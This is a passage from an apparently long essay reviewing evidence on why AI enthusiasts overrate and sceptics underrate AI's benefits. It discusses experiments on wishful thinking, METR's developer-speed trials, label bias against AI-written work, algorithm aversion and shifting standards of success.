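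Beliefs about AI's economic effects may also be dividing people along political lines. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports on a survey by Borwein and colleagues of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. The researchers sorted people into four groups by how they expected AI to affect things such as prices, product quality and jobs, and found that these beliefs aligned with political preferences. The finding does not show which came first. People may adopt their party's view of AI, or concern about what employers will do to workers may shape both their choice of party and their view of AI.

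The parties also still agree about a lot. According to Labow, similar proportions of Democrats and Republicans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. They disagree more about the environment and competition with other countries, which divided them long before chatbots existed. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% of adults trusted neither. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), but more than half of Republicans think it is developing too fast.

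The German results are consistent with AI being only loosely tied to politics. Hemesath and Tepe expected views on regulation to have weaker effects than feelings about AI, partly because earlier research had found that ideology explained little of people's views on regulating it. The main exception was predicting reoffending, and people already have political loyalties on crime. Political attitudes to a task may therefore shape how people judge AI that does it. People could divide along party lines over AI in courtrooms, but judge its use in a parking office by whether they like computers.

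If AI becomes a regular subject of party conflict, evidence may persuade people less. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports survey experiments in which evidence influenced partisans, but less so when the political setting was hostile. Velez and Liu found something similar when they compared mild arguments with vitriolic ones. A study of AI tutors published during an angry election campaign might then convince fewer people than the same study published a year earlier.

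## What leads enthusiasts and users to overrate benefits?

People can expect too much of a technology even when they have nothing to gain from it. Clark, Robert and Hampton (2016), in *The Technology Effect*, argue that people gradually come to associate technology with success, because successful inventions change everyday life while failed ones soon disappear from view. The mere mention of technology then makes a good outcome seem more likely. They tested this idea in three studies of undergraduates.

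### Technology as a sign of success

In the first study, 63 students made six imaginary investments, each time dividing $100,000 between a bank deposit that paid a fixed 5% a year and the stock of a single industry. Other students had rated some of these industries as high-tech, such as nanotechnology and medical devices, and some as low-tech, such as insurance and restaurants. Every stock had the same possible returns and probabilities, averaging 6.5%, so the students had no reason to prefer one industry to another. Yet on average they put 43% of the money into the stock when the industry was high-tech and 39% when it was low-tech.

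Students also saw a graph of each stock's past price. Half the students saw only steep rises of about 20% a year, and the other half saw only nearly flat lines.

| Industry | Share invested, rising graph | Share invested, flat graph |
|---|---|---|
| High-tech | 46.1% | 40.5% |
| Low-tech | 38.4% | 38.9% |

The preference for technology depended almost entirely on the rising graphs. Students took a rise as a promising sign for nanotechnology but ignored the same rise for insurance. When another 84 students divided their money among ten industries at once, they put 60% of it into the five high-tech ones.

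Some students may not have believed the stated probabilities. Those who already thought nanotechnology had better prospects than insurance may have kept that view despite the figures they were given. The money was also imaginary, so others may have picked whatever sounded more exciting.

The second study tested whether unfamiliar technology makes people more optimistic than familiar technology. 143 students imagined working in groups of five for a company that mined thorium, a metal. Each student privately requested an amount of thorium. If a group asked for more than the mine produced, its members got nothing. Otherwise, each received sweets in proportion to their request. Students knew the minimum the mine would produce, and that there was a 20% or 50% chance of more. The researchers varied whether the possible extra came from solar technology, swarm robotics (many simple robots working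 together) or random variation in mining.

Greater optimism about the extra thorium should lead a student to request more. The average request was 20.1 units with swarm robotics, 16.7 with solar technology and 17.3 with random variation. Clark and colleagues think that familiar inventions no longer feel like "technology". They suggest that people take solar panels for granted, while swarm robotics still fits the general idea of technology as a source of wonders, and so makes people think of success. Knowledge of swarm robotics can't easily explain the result, because students in a preliminary survey had rated its chance of success much lower than that of solar technology.

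This is weak evidence about familiarity. The difference between the two technologies is barely statistically significant, and only in a one-sided test. The difference came entirely from students who had a 50% chance of extra thorium. With swarm robotics, they requested 11 units more than students with a 20% chance, whereas in the other groups the chance made almost no difference. On average, students with a 20% chance requested somewhat less with swarm robotics than with the alternatives. Unfamiliar technology may therefore have made students pay more attention to the odds, not simply become more hopeful. The study also used only one technology of each kind, and robots that might dig have a more obvious use in a mine than solar panels.

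In the third study, students sorted words into categories as fast as they could. Nearly all of them (58 of 60) were faster when technology shared a category with success than when it shared one with failure. When products such as lasers and hammers replaced industries, 49 of 53 students showed the same pattern. The association therefore seems real and common, but these results don't show that it is mistaken or that it caused the investments in the first study.

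None of these students had any reason to want nanotechnology to do better than insurance, so the technology effect can lead people to overestimate a technology even when they have no motive to. An enthusiast who expects too much of an AI tutor may only be generalising from the success of smartphones and vaccines.

### Does a stake make people more optimistic?

Many enthusiasts have a stake in a technology. Comparing investors with everyone else can't show whether having a stake makes people optimistic, because optimists are more likely to invest. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, avoided this problem by giving people stakes at random.

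In this experiment, 145 Oxford students looked at charts of past wheat prices and predicted the price on a later day. Some were "farmers", who earned more if the price was high, and others were "bakers", who earned more if it was low. Both groups could also earn a bonus for accuracy. Both saw the same charts, which Mayraz had adapted from real stock prices, and nothing they did could affect the price.

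The farmers' predictions were £452 higher on average (standard error £123), on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. That is less than 4% of the scale, but the students had a reason to shift their predictions in the opposite direction. A cautious farmer might predict a low price so that the accuracy bonus would make up for a poor harvest payment. Thirteen students admitted to adjusting their predictions, and Mayraz left them out of the main result. Including them reduces the gap to £390.

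Mayraz also used the experiment to compare two theories of wishful thinking. In one, people in effect choose a pleasant belief but hold back because errors are costly. Suppose a farmer would honestly expect a price of $\mu_0$ but settles on $\mu_1$. Let κ be how much the farmer earns per pound of price, α the size of the accuracy bonus, σ² the variance of the farmer's honest belief, and η the weight the farmer gives to enjoying the prospect of a good payment. Leaving out terms that don't depend on $\mu_1$, the farmer maximises

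$$\eta \kappa \mu_1 - (1-\eta)\,\alpha\,\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mu_1 - \mu_0 = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta} \cdot \frac{\kappa\sigma^2}{\alpha}.$$

Raising the bonus from £1 to £5 should therefore cut the bias to a fifth. In the other theory, the wish distorts people's judgement before they weigh any costs, so the bonus makes no difference. The bias is then ψκσ², where ψ measures how prone the person is to wishful thinking.

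Mayraz offered groups maximum bonuses of £1, £2 and £5, and the gap between farmers and bakers did not shrink as the bonus rose. The results were statistically incompatible with the first theory's prediction but compatible with the second's. Both theories predict more bias when people are less certain, and the gap was larger for the charts that students found harder to predict.

The second theory has the same form as Little's model, in which a motive can look exactly like a prior. Mayraz (2013) illustrates this in a later version of *Wishful Thinking*, where an optimist with a stake in the outcome judges the odds like someone who believes that nature had their interests in mind. If the theory also holds for large sums, which an experiment with a £5 bonus can't establish, an investor with a fortune at risk would be no less biased than one with a few pounds at risk.

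Mayraz also randomly assigned roles to whole sessions rather than to individual students, so each of the twelve sessions was all farmers or all bakers. But Mayraz calculated the margin of error as if only predictions by the same student might be related. If students in the same session tended to think alike, the result is less certain than it appears.

A later experiment found the opposite. Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, ran a modified version online with 181 people, including a neutral group without a role. The bakers' predictions were $427 higher than the farmers', so on average both groups leaned towards the price that would hurt them. Only farmers who were comfortable with risk were too optimistic. One possible reason for the difference is that these farmers may not have earned real money from a high price. The only payments Huseynov and colleagues describe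 are a fixed fee and a prize for accuracy.

Huseynov and colleagues also asked cattle producers, acting as buyers or sellers, to estimate bulls' market prices from videos. These producers did show an optimistic bias, but it disappeared when they also received breeding data. This fits the pattern in Mayraz's charts, where wishes mattered more when the evidence was less conclusive.

Other experiments on wishful thinking have given similarly mixed results. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, found only 30 experiments in which researchers had varied how much people wanted an outcome they couldn't influence. In the most common design, participants learn what share of a deck of cards is marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them money. They predict a marked card more often when it would win them money. But in experiments that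 asked for the probability of a chance event instead of a yes-or-no prediction, wishes had essentially no effect.

Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, call the direct evidence "at best, mixed". They suggest that people who have no idea what will happen guess the outcome they hope for. In experiments with trivia questions, for example, wishes affected the answers only when both options seemed equally plausible. However, guessing doesn't explain Mayraz's results well. The students who felt more confident in their predictions showed more bias, as did those who thought market prices were predictable.

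Forecasts may also be less open to wishful thinking than other judgements. Most of the evidence that Kunda collected concerned judgements that nobody would check, such as how convincing an article on caffeine was. Someone making a forecast knows that the outcome will be revealed, and may keep their hopes down to avoid looking foolish or feeling disappointed. This restraint should be stronger for a claim that a coding tool will save an hour today than for a claim that AI will transform medicine in twenty years.

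Evidence that people expect what they want also doesn't establish wishful thinking. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, while 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Wishful thinking could explain this, but so could differences in what the two groups knew about the candidates. Some people may also have come to support the candidate they thought would win.

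### Why do an AI company's staff expect more than the public?

The same problem arises with a survey by the AI company Anthropic, reported in *The AI expectations gap* (2026). Of its staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults, although the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

A personal stake in AI is one possible explanation. People who work for an AI company often own shares in it, and they have bet part of their careers on the technology. Present abilities are easier to check than future ones, so wishful thinking should distort forecasts more, which would explain why the groups agreed about the present. But two groups free of wishful thinking would show the same pattern if they started with different expectations of how fast AI will improve.

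A weak motive could explain the gap only if many people were close to undecided. In Thaler's experiment on political news, people's wishes multiplied the odds they gave by about 1.2. If people answer "yes" to the survey question when they think the discovery is more likely than not, a motive of that strength would change the answer only for those whose unbiased estimate was between about 45% and 50%. Shares and a career may well be a stronger motive than party loyalty, but they would have to be much stronger to explain a gap of 52 percentage points.

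Staff may also be optimistic because of what they know. They see how each new model compares with the last and may work with models that the public hasn't seen, so they have better evidence about the pace of progress. That evidence could make them more accurate, or it could lead them to overestimate how easily progress in the laboratory turns into scientific discoveries.

Self-selection could produce much of the gap even if nobody changed their mind. A scientist who thinks AI will soon make great discoveries has more reason to apply to Anthropic, and to stay, than one who thinks it won't. Enthusiastic employees may also have been more willing to answer the survey. To separate self-selection from the effects of working there, a researcher could survey applicants before the company hires or rejects them, then survey both groups again a year later.

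Anthropic's staff also have some control over the outcome. Krizan and Windschitl exclude such cases from their definition of wishful thinking, because wanting something can be a good reason to expect it. A runner who wants to win a race will train harder, and staff who want AI to make discoveries can work towards that. The gap also doesn't show which group is closer to the truth, and the public may be expecting too little.

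### Why doesn't using a tool correct the estimate?

People can overrate a technology's benefits even after using it. In METR's early-2025 trial, AI made experienced developers 19% slower. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time beforehand, and afterwards they still estimated that it had saved them 20%.

The tasks took two hours on average. Before learning whether they could use AI on a task, the developers forecast how long it would take with and without it. They recorded their screens, submitted their code for the project's usual review and reported how long they had worked. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of the recordings to see how the developers had spent their time. The researchers also examined 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown, such as the projects' high standards and the developers' limited practice with AI tools, and found evidence that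 five contributed.

METR paid the developers $150 an hour with or without AI, so they had no direct financial reason to overrate it. The outside forecasts also suggest that people can overrate AI without a financial stake in it. Machine learning experts, some of them from leading AI companies, expected AI to cut the time by 38%, and economists expected 39%.

Doing the work barely changed the developers' minds, but it also gave them little evidence of how AI affected their speed. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Each developer completed about 15 tasks, roughly half with AI. If the standard deviation of task times was as large as the average, a developer's average for eight AI tasks would typically differ from their average for seven tasks without AI by about 50% through luck alone. A slowdown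 of 19% would be almost impossible to notice, so a developer could honestly have kept their original estimate, give or take a few points.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu and colleagues found a similar error on much simpler tasks. For the main comparison, they asked 600 people to predict how long tasks such as adding 27 and 56 would take. A group of 1,001 people, including some of the 600, did the tasks either on their own or with GPT-4o, an AI model from 2024.

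| How people did the task | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The measured average saving of 7.5 seconds was small enough to be due to chance, and AI made people 10 seconds slower on the easier half of the tasks. The effect varied widely between tasks. AI saved people about a minute and a half when they wrote a longer product review, but slowed them by half a minute when they only had to name one Olympic medallist.

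People seem to have overlooked the time it takes to type a request. Participants with AI spent an average of 48.7 seconds writing their prompts, longer than the 43.3 seconds people had predicted for the whole task, and another 37.6 seconds dealing with the answer. When Yu and colleagues asked about help from a highly intelligent person instead, people expected to save only about 11 seconds, apparently because they gave more weight to the time needed to ask a human.

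In another of the studies, 592 people were randomly assigned to start with two tasks using AI, two tasks on their own, or no tasks. They then chose whether to use AI for two more easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started on their own. Those who had started with AI were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. As in METR's trial, nobody had done the same task both ways, so they had little chance to discover the error by using AI. The study covered only a single session, and some people may have kept using AI because the chat window was already open.

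In the main comparison, using AI for such tasks did make the work feel easier, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. But people overestimated this benefit too, because they expected the work to be harder without AI than it was.

If wishful thinking causes the illusion, AI enthusiasts should predict larger savings than sceptics. Enthusiasts used AI more, but the savings they predicted were not significantly larger. This is some evidence against wishful thinking, but the analysis combined predictions about help from AI with predictions about help from another person. Enthusiasm for AI is no reason to expect more from a human helper, so combining the two could have hidden a real effect.

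The same analysis found that people who disliked thinking predicted larger savings. The main text states that need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, "positively predicts" the savings, but the appendix gives a negative relationship, which matches the paper's own interpretation.

The companion paper, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, used nearly the same design. Yu and colleagues collected predictions from 401 people and timed 836, though some people again did both. People expected AI to save 68.5 seconds. Their attitudes to AI and how often they used it did not predict the size of their error in this study either. Neither paper mentions sharing data with the other. The sample sizes, results and some of the tasks differ, which suggests the data are at least partly separate, but the studies come from the same team and shouldn't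 count as two independent confirmations.

The technology effect, METR's first trial and both papers by Yu and colleagues therefore show that people's judgements were miscalibrated, but not that motives were the cause. Participants may have wanted a particular answer to be true, but the researchers did not vary what they wanted, and simpler explanations fit the results. Mayraz's experiment is better evidence that having a stake in an outcome can make people too optimistic, although it concerned wheat prices rather than technology, and the later version did not reproduce the result.

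### Are users of newer tools still too optimistic?

Sceptics still quote the slowdown found in METR's first trial, although the AI tools it tested are now old. METR's second experiment included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The raw time savings were 18% for the ten returning developers and 4% for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't establish that AI made either group faster.

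METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because some developers stayed out of the study and others held back tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to risk having to work without AI.

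A simple example shows how much this selection effect could matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours unaided, and that AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves four of the 20 hours, or 20%. If the developer withholds three of those four tasks from the experiment, the remaining tasks would take 14 hours unaided, and AI saves one hour, or about 7%.

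However, developers withheld tasks on which they *expected* AI to help, and the first trial showed how unreliable such expectations can be. If they misjudged which tasks AI would speed up, withholding those tasks would have distorted the result less. METR's view that the savings were larger also rests on conversations with developers, who might still have been too optimistic. Task times had also become harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy. The second experiment therefore gives reason to think users were right to expect some speedup by early 2026, but no reason to accept their own figures for its size.

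In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

These answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a researcher uses AI to do 24 hours' worth of work in eight hours. If half of that work consists of extras worth only a quarter as much as the researcher's usual work, the day's output is worth 12 + 3 = 15 hours of usual work. The researcher works three times as fast but produces only about 1.9 times as much value. An enthusiast who quotes the speed figure as a measure of value would overstate the benefit, even though the researcher reported nothing false.

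The workers also seem to have found the questions hard. METR asked what fraction of their work's value they could have produced without AI, and how long it would have taken them to produce work of equal value. The two answers should have matched but differed noticeably, and wanting AI to look good doesn't obviously explain the difference.

Looking back to March 2025, the workers estimated that AI had already been increasing the value of their work by a factor of 1.3. METR's first trial was under way at that time, and it found that AI slowed developers down. The two results concern different people and different outcomes, so both could be true. But the workers may also have estimated their earlier gain by taking their current estimate and lowering it a little.

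METR looked more closely at seven workers who had given at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater increase in value. It found public results of the AI-assisted work for only two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. In answer to another question, the median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. This suggests that many people sincerely value the tools, but nobody had to pay, and METR considers the answers weak evidence.

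METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they corrected their estimates because they knew about the first trial. It also suggests that they may have overcorrected, may do different kinds of work, or may be less able to switch to tasks on which AI is especially useful.

METR's recruitment method could also have contributed. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and those with a striking story about AI may have been more eager to reply. The response rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts, so the staff sample probably included more people who were lukewarm about AI. METR's staff may also have their own motive, since METR is well known for showing that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

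## What leads sceptics to underrate benefits?

Sceptics can have as much at stake as enthusiasts. An illustrator who is losing commissions to image generators has a reason to hope that the pictures look bad. A teacher who has spent twenty years learning to explain fractions may not want to hear that a chatbot explains them as well. The bakers in Mayraz's experiment, who hoped for low wheat prices, predicted lower prices than the farmers did.

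### Reasons to want a technology to fail

In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues argue that many academics, writers and artists accept weak arguments against AI because AI threatens their income and status. The four authors' own views of AI range from cautious optimism to extreme worry. They repeat Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. But taxi drivers know a lot about carrying passengers, and Kumar and colleagues concede that these critics are also experts on the institutions that AI may be damaging.

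The essay offers examples rather than experimental evidence, and survey evidence about threatened jobs is hard to interpret. Women mistrust AI more than men do, and Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* suggests that this may be because their jobs tend to expose them to it more. But people who encounter AI at work may also mistrust it because they have seen more of its mistakes. Fear can also lead people to overrate a technology. An illustrator worried about image generators, for example, may think they are better than they are.

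Moral objections can also influence factual judgements. Someone who thinks AI companies stole artists' work may conclude that the resulting pictures are worthless, although theft wouldn't make them any less useful. Kumar and colleagues suspect a similar effect in complaints about AI's environmental impact. They estimate that a year of heavy chatbot use emits about 11 kg of carbon dioxide, less than a thousandth of an average American's emissions, and point out that data centres existed for decades before these complaints took off. The timing alone proves little, since AI also gave people a new reason to expect data centres to multiply, a concern Kumar and colleagues take more seriously.

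People who praise a technology can lose their group's goodwill. In some circles, according to Kumar and colleagues, opposing AI signals moral seriousness, and anyone who dissents can expect a pile-on. Disclosing AI use can also lower trust, as it did in 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). A teacher who fears such reactions might tell colleagues that an AI tutor is useless but use it at home.

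That teacher's silence would also mislead colleagues who have no preference about whether the tutor works. Suppose ten teachers try the tutor and six find it helpful. If three of those six keep quiet, everyone else hears about three successes and four failures, and could reasonably conclude that the tutor usually fails.

### Disliking what a finding would imply

People may doubt a finding because they dislike the policy it seems to support. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay of Duke University called this solution aversion and tested it in three experiments with between 120 and 188 participants each. The university's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes one in which Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then evaluated a proposed response. Among Republicans, 22% believed that the rise would be at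 least that large when the response was a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. The response made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

Liberals showed the same tendency in an experiment on violent home break-ins. When the proposed solution was to loosen gun laws, those who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

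The experimenters varied the proposed response, so different prior beliefs about the climate can't easily explain the gap among Republicans. However, a text that recommends a carbon tax may seem to come from political opponents, which would give Republicans an honest reason to trust it less. The samples were also small. If half of the participants were Republicans, each of the two percentages describes fewer than 50 people.

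Campbell and Kay later joined a much larger project, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten kinds of message on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by between 1 and 4 percentage points, and the effects differed little between the parties. The project measured attitudes to the environment, not belief in a forecast, so its results don't refute the earlier experiment, but they are a reason not to expect gaps of 33 points elsewhere.

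If solution aversion extends to technology, a head teacher could trigger it by accident. If the head announced that a successful tutor would let the school employ fewer maths teachers, the staff might doubt the exam results. The same results might convince them if the head had promised smaller classes instead.

### Ratings of work with an AI label

Many researchers have asked people to rate writing or pictures that carry an AI label or a human one. Let $R_{AA}$ be the average rating of AI work with an AI label, $R_{AH}$ the rating of AI work with a human label, and $R_{HH}$ the rating of human work with a human label. Then

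$$R_{AA} - R_{HH} = (R_{AA} - R_{AH}) + (R_{AH} - R_{HH}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the label, since the work is the same in both terms. The second is the difference in quality as the raters see it, since the label is the same. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that many experiments use work from only one source, usually human. These experiments can measure the effect of a label but can't show whether AI's work is good.

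*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans) reports the largest set of experiments on creative writing. In 16 preregistered experiments, 27,491 participants gave lower ratings to writing when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to write it. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. That would lower a rating of 5.0 to about 4.7. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an early version of the research, found no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories, but lower ratings for emotional poems written in the first person.

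In an experiment with 3,590 people, described in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, Raj and colleagues asked some participants to judge a text as art and others to judge qualities such as coherence and logic. The penalty for AI writing was no smaller in the second group. A text is equally coherent whoever wrote it, so this result looks more like a moral or aesthetic objection affecting factual judgement than taste alone. Taste may still contribute, because a reader may value a poem more if its author has felt what it describes, and the researchers did find that perceived authenticity helped to explain the lower ratings.

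Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, found that raters couldn't tell unlabelled AI texts from human ones, yet favoured texts marked "Human Generated" by a preference score of over 30%. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 556 people judged which passages best captured a literary style. They chose the AI passages 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when the labels were swapped. AI models acting as judges showed the same bias, choosing correctly labelled AI passages only 29.8% of the time. Because these models have no livelihoods to protect, associations learned from text can produce the bias on their own.

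Other experiments have found smaller effects or none. In *Know Your Author* (2026), Todasco gave 254 people one of two very short stories and found that labels had no reliable effect on average ratings, though they did change how long people thought the story had taken to write. People with more positive attitudes to AI were more likely to recommend the stories with an AI label, but not those with a human label. In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), De Rooij combined results from experiments on visual art and found a small average effect on people's emotional responses and a moderate one on the meaning they saw in the work. The effects varied with the viewers' age and the style of art.

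A label can also be useful information. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), British adults thought an article less accurate when it carried an AI label. Readers who can't check an article have good reason to consider who or what wrote it, and language models invent facts. That reason doesn't apply when readers have the whole text and only need to judge whether it is coherent.

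To measure the effects of an item's source and its label, researchers must vary the two separately. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with relationship advice. People rated the AI advice higher in overall quality than the human advice, whichever label it carried. But 31% of participants failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may have paid little attention to the labels.

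### Judging the logic of an AI text

Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, gave 129 Chinese university students two unlabelled passages on why children lack critical thinking skills and asked them to rate the logical argument in each from 1 to 5. Some students had a 30-minute lesson on logical argument first. The first passage, by Wenxin Yiyan, an AI model from the Chinese company Baidu, had a clear structure but cited research that did not exist. The second, by a student, was livelier but contained little effective reasoning.

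| Group | AI passage | Student's passage | Recognised the AI passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With lesson | 3.46 | 3.78 | 93% |
| Without lesson | 3.56 | 4.20 | 90% |

Both groups preferred the student's passage, although the difference was only borderline in the group that had the lesson. The lesson lowered the rating of the student's passage but had no clear effect on the rating of the AI passage, perhaps because the lesson helped people notice weak reasoning behind a fluent style.

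The students' explanations were one-sided. Those who preferred the human passage overlooked the structure of the AI one, while those who preferred the AI passage mistook its invented research for real evidence. Cun and colleagues conclude that opinions of AI's reasoning determined the ratings. In a second sample, they then found that people's opinions of AI's logic best predicted which passage they preferred.

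This is weaker evidence than the label experiments, because the passages differed in quality as well as source. The students also gave their opinions of AI after rating the passages, so someone who found the first passage illogical and guessed that AI wrote it had a new reason to call AI illogical. The direction of the link is also unclear. In the paper's table of averages, people who rated the AI passage lower had a slightly better opinion of AI's logic (3.76) than those who rated it higher (3.46). Either the column headings are swapped or the data contradict the conclusion.

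A related habit could keep sceptics' opinions of AI low even if they have no wish to think badly of it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit unlabelled pictures they like to human artists. The study doesn't show whether liking a picture makes people think a human made it, or the reverse. Either way, a person who credits the best AI pictures to humans and recognises only the clumsy ones as AI will honestly believe that AI can do less than it can.

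### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists had found a similar reluctance to trust simpler software. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often avoided it, even when it predicted students' performance better than a human did. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg and colleagues found an opposite effect, algorithm appreciation, in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person.

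The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had generally not seen the algorithm fail. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answers even slightly. The type of task is a less reliable guide to whether people will trust an algorithm. Brookings reports that the gap in trust between humans and AI is smallest in medicine, yet one of the standard demonstrations of algorithm aversion concerns medical diagnosis.

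Newer research on AI suggests that the kind of mistake people see may also matter. The main hypothesis of *Human Learning about AI* (2024) is that people judge AI by the features that make a task easy or hard for humans. A person who can't count the letters in a word probably can't plan an essay either, but a chatbot might fail at the first and do the second well. A user who sees the chatbot miscount letters could therefore underrate it without wanting it to be bad.

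### How safe must a self-driving car be?

Algorithm aversion could have serious consequences if it stops people from using safer cars. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, surveyed 4,566 Americans in three studies. About half said how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they rode in it, and the rest answered the same question about a human ride-sharing driver. Everyone also rated their own driving.

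| Study | People | Rating of own driving | Safety they required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,745 | Median: 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them | Only 11% would accept a self-driving car 10% safer than average |
| 2 | 896 | Median: safer than 76% of drivers | Usually more from a car than from a human |
| 3 | 1,925 | Average: safer than 73% of drivers, or 61% after a warning about overconfidence | Average: safer than 79% of drivers for a car, 68% for a human |

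People who thought they drove very safely demanded more from a self-driving car. That would be sensible if they were right, but most people can't be safer than three-quarters of drivers. The third study tested whether this overconfidence caused the high demands. Half the participants read that most people overestimate their abilities, including their driving. They then rated themselves lower and demanded less of a human driver, but their demands of a self-driving car did not clearly change.

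Some people, however, were more lenient towards self-driving cars. In the second study, 19 of the 449 people who answered about a self-driving car would have ridden in one that drove as badly as the very worst drivers in the country. Only one of the 447 who answered about a human driver would have ridden with someone that bad.

These studies measure what people would accept, not how much benefit they think a car offers. The question specified how safe the car was, so someone who demanded a safer one had not necessarily underestimated its safety. They may have disliked giving up control, or doubted that anyone could know the figure. The personal benefit is also tiny. In the survey's example, a car 10% safer than average would cut a person's lifetime risk of dying in a crash from 1 in 600 to 1 in 660.

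Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation RAND that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than average, instead of waiting for nearly perfect ones, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. They also warn that participants were answering about a hypothetical future and might behave differently in practice. The third study took place in May 2018, soon after a self-driving Uber killed someone in Arizona.

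### Keeping a welcome result past its date

Sceptics can also underrate a technology by relying on evidence that was once accurate. For example, METR found that AI slowed experienced developers down in early 2025. In February 2026, it reported that newer tools probably did speed developers up, though it could not tell from its new data by how much. Five months later, Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* ("Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%", 2026) still presented the slowdown as news, and the summary beneath the headline did not mention the follow-up.

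Repeating an old result isn't proof of bias, because corrections reach fewer people than striking findings do. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* describes the first result as "all over the place" and reports the February update, which the blogger came across only later. A sceptic who learns of the update and keeps quoting the slowdown in the present tense has less excuse. The case for bias is stronger still if they also dismiss favourable trials from 2023 on the grounds that the tools have changed.

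Sceptics can still legitimately cite the first trial. In *What AI code costs you after it is written*, Vonk (2026) criticises people who use the 19% "as a club", but thinks the study still shows that developers can't reliably judge their own speed. There is also evidence for sceptics to cite about current tools. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI made coding more productive, but that the gains did not fully carry through to the software the firms produced. With AI agents, reviews of new code took longer and more of the code needed revision. A study described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

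### Moving the standard of success

A sceptic who used to say that AI slows programmers down might now say that faster coding is irrelevant unless more software reaches users. The number of releases may well be the better measure, and some people preferred it all along. But if the sceptic judged AI by coding time while the results were unfavourable, changing the measure afterwards hides that AI has met the first standard. Vonk avoids this by calling the gain in writing speed "settled" before discussing the burden of review and debugging.

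Chess is a well-known example of a standard that moved. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after IBM's computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

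Hofstadter may have been right to change the standard. Deep Blue played by searching enormous numbers of positions and could do little else, so winning at chess turned out to be poor evidence of general intelligence. He also admitted that he had changed his mind. The change would look more like motivated reasoning if he had denied ever holding the earlier view, or had kept chess as the standard until computers began to win.

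*The human-authorship halo* offers experimental evidence of shifting standards, although the shift came from authorship labels and not from AI's success. Judges inverted their criteria depending on the label, so the same feature of a passage could count as a strength in a human author and a weakness in an AI. New information about what AI can do can't explain this change.

### When is it reasonable to discount a claim?

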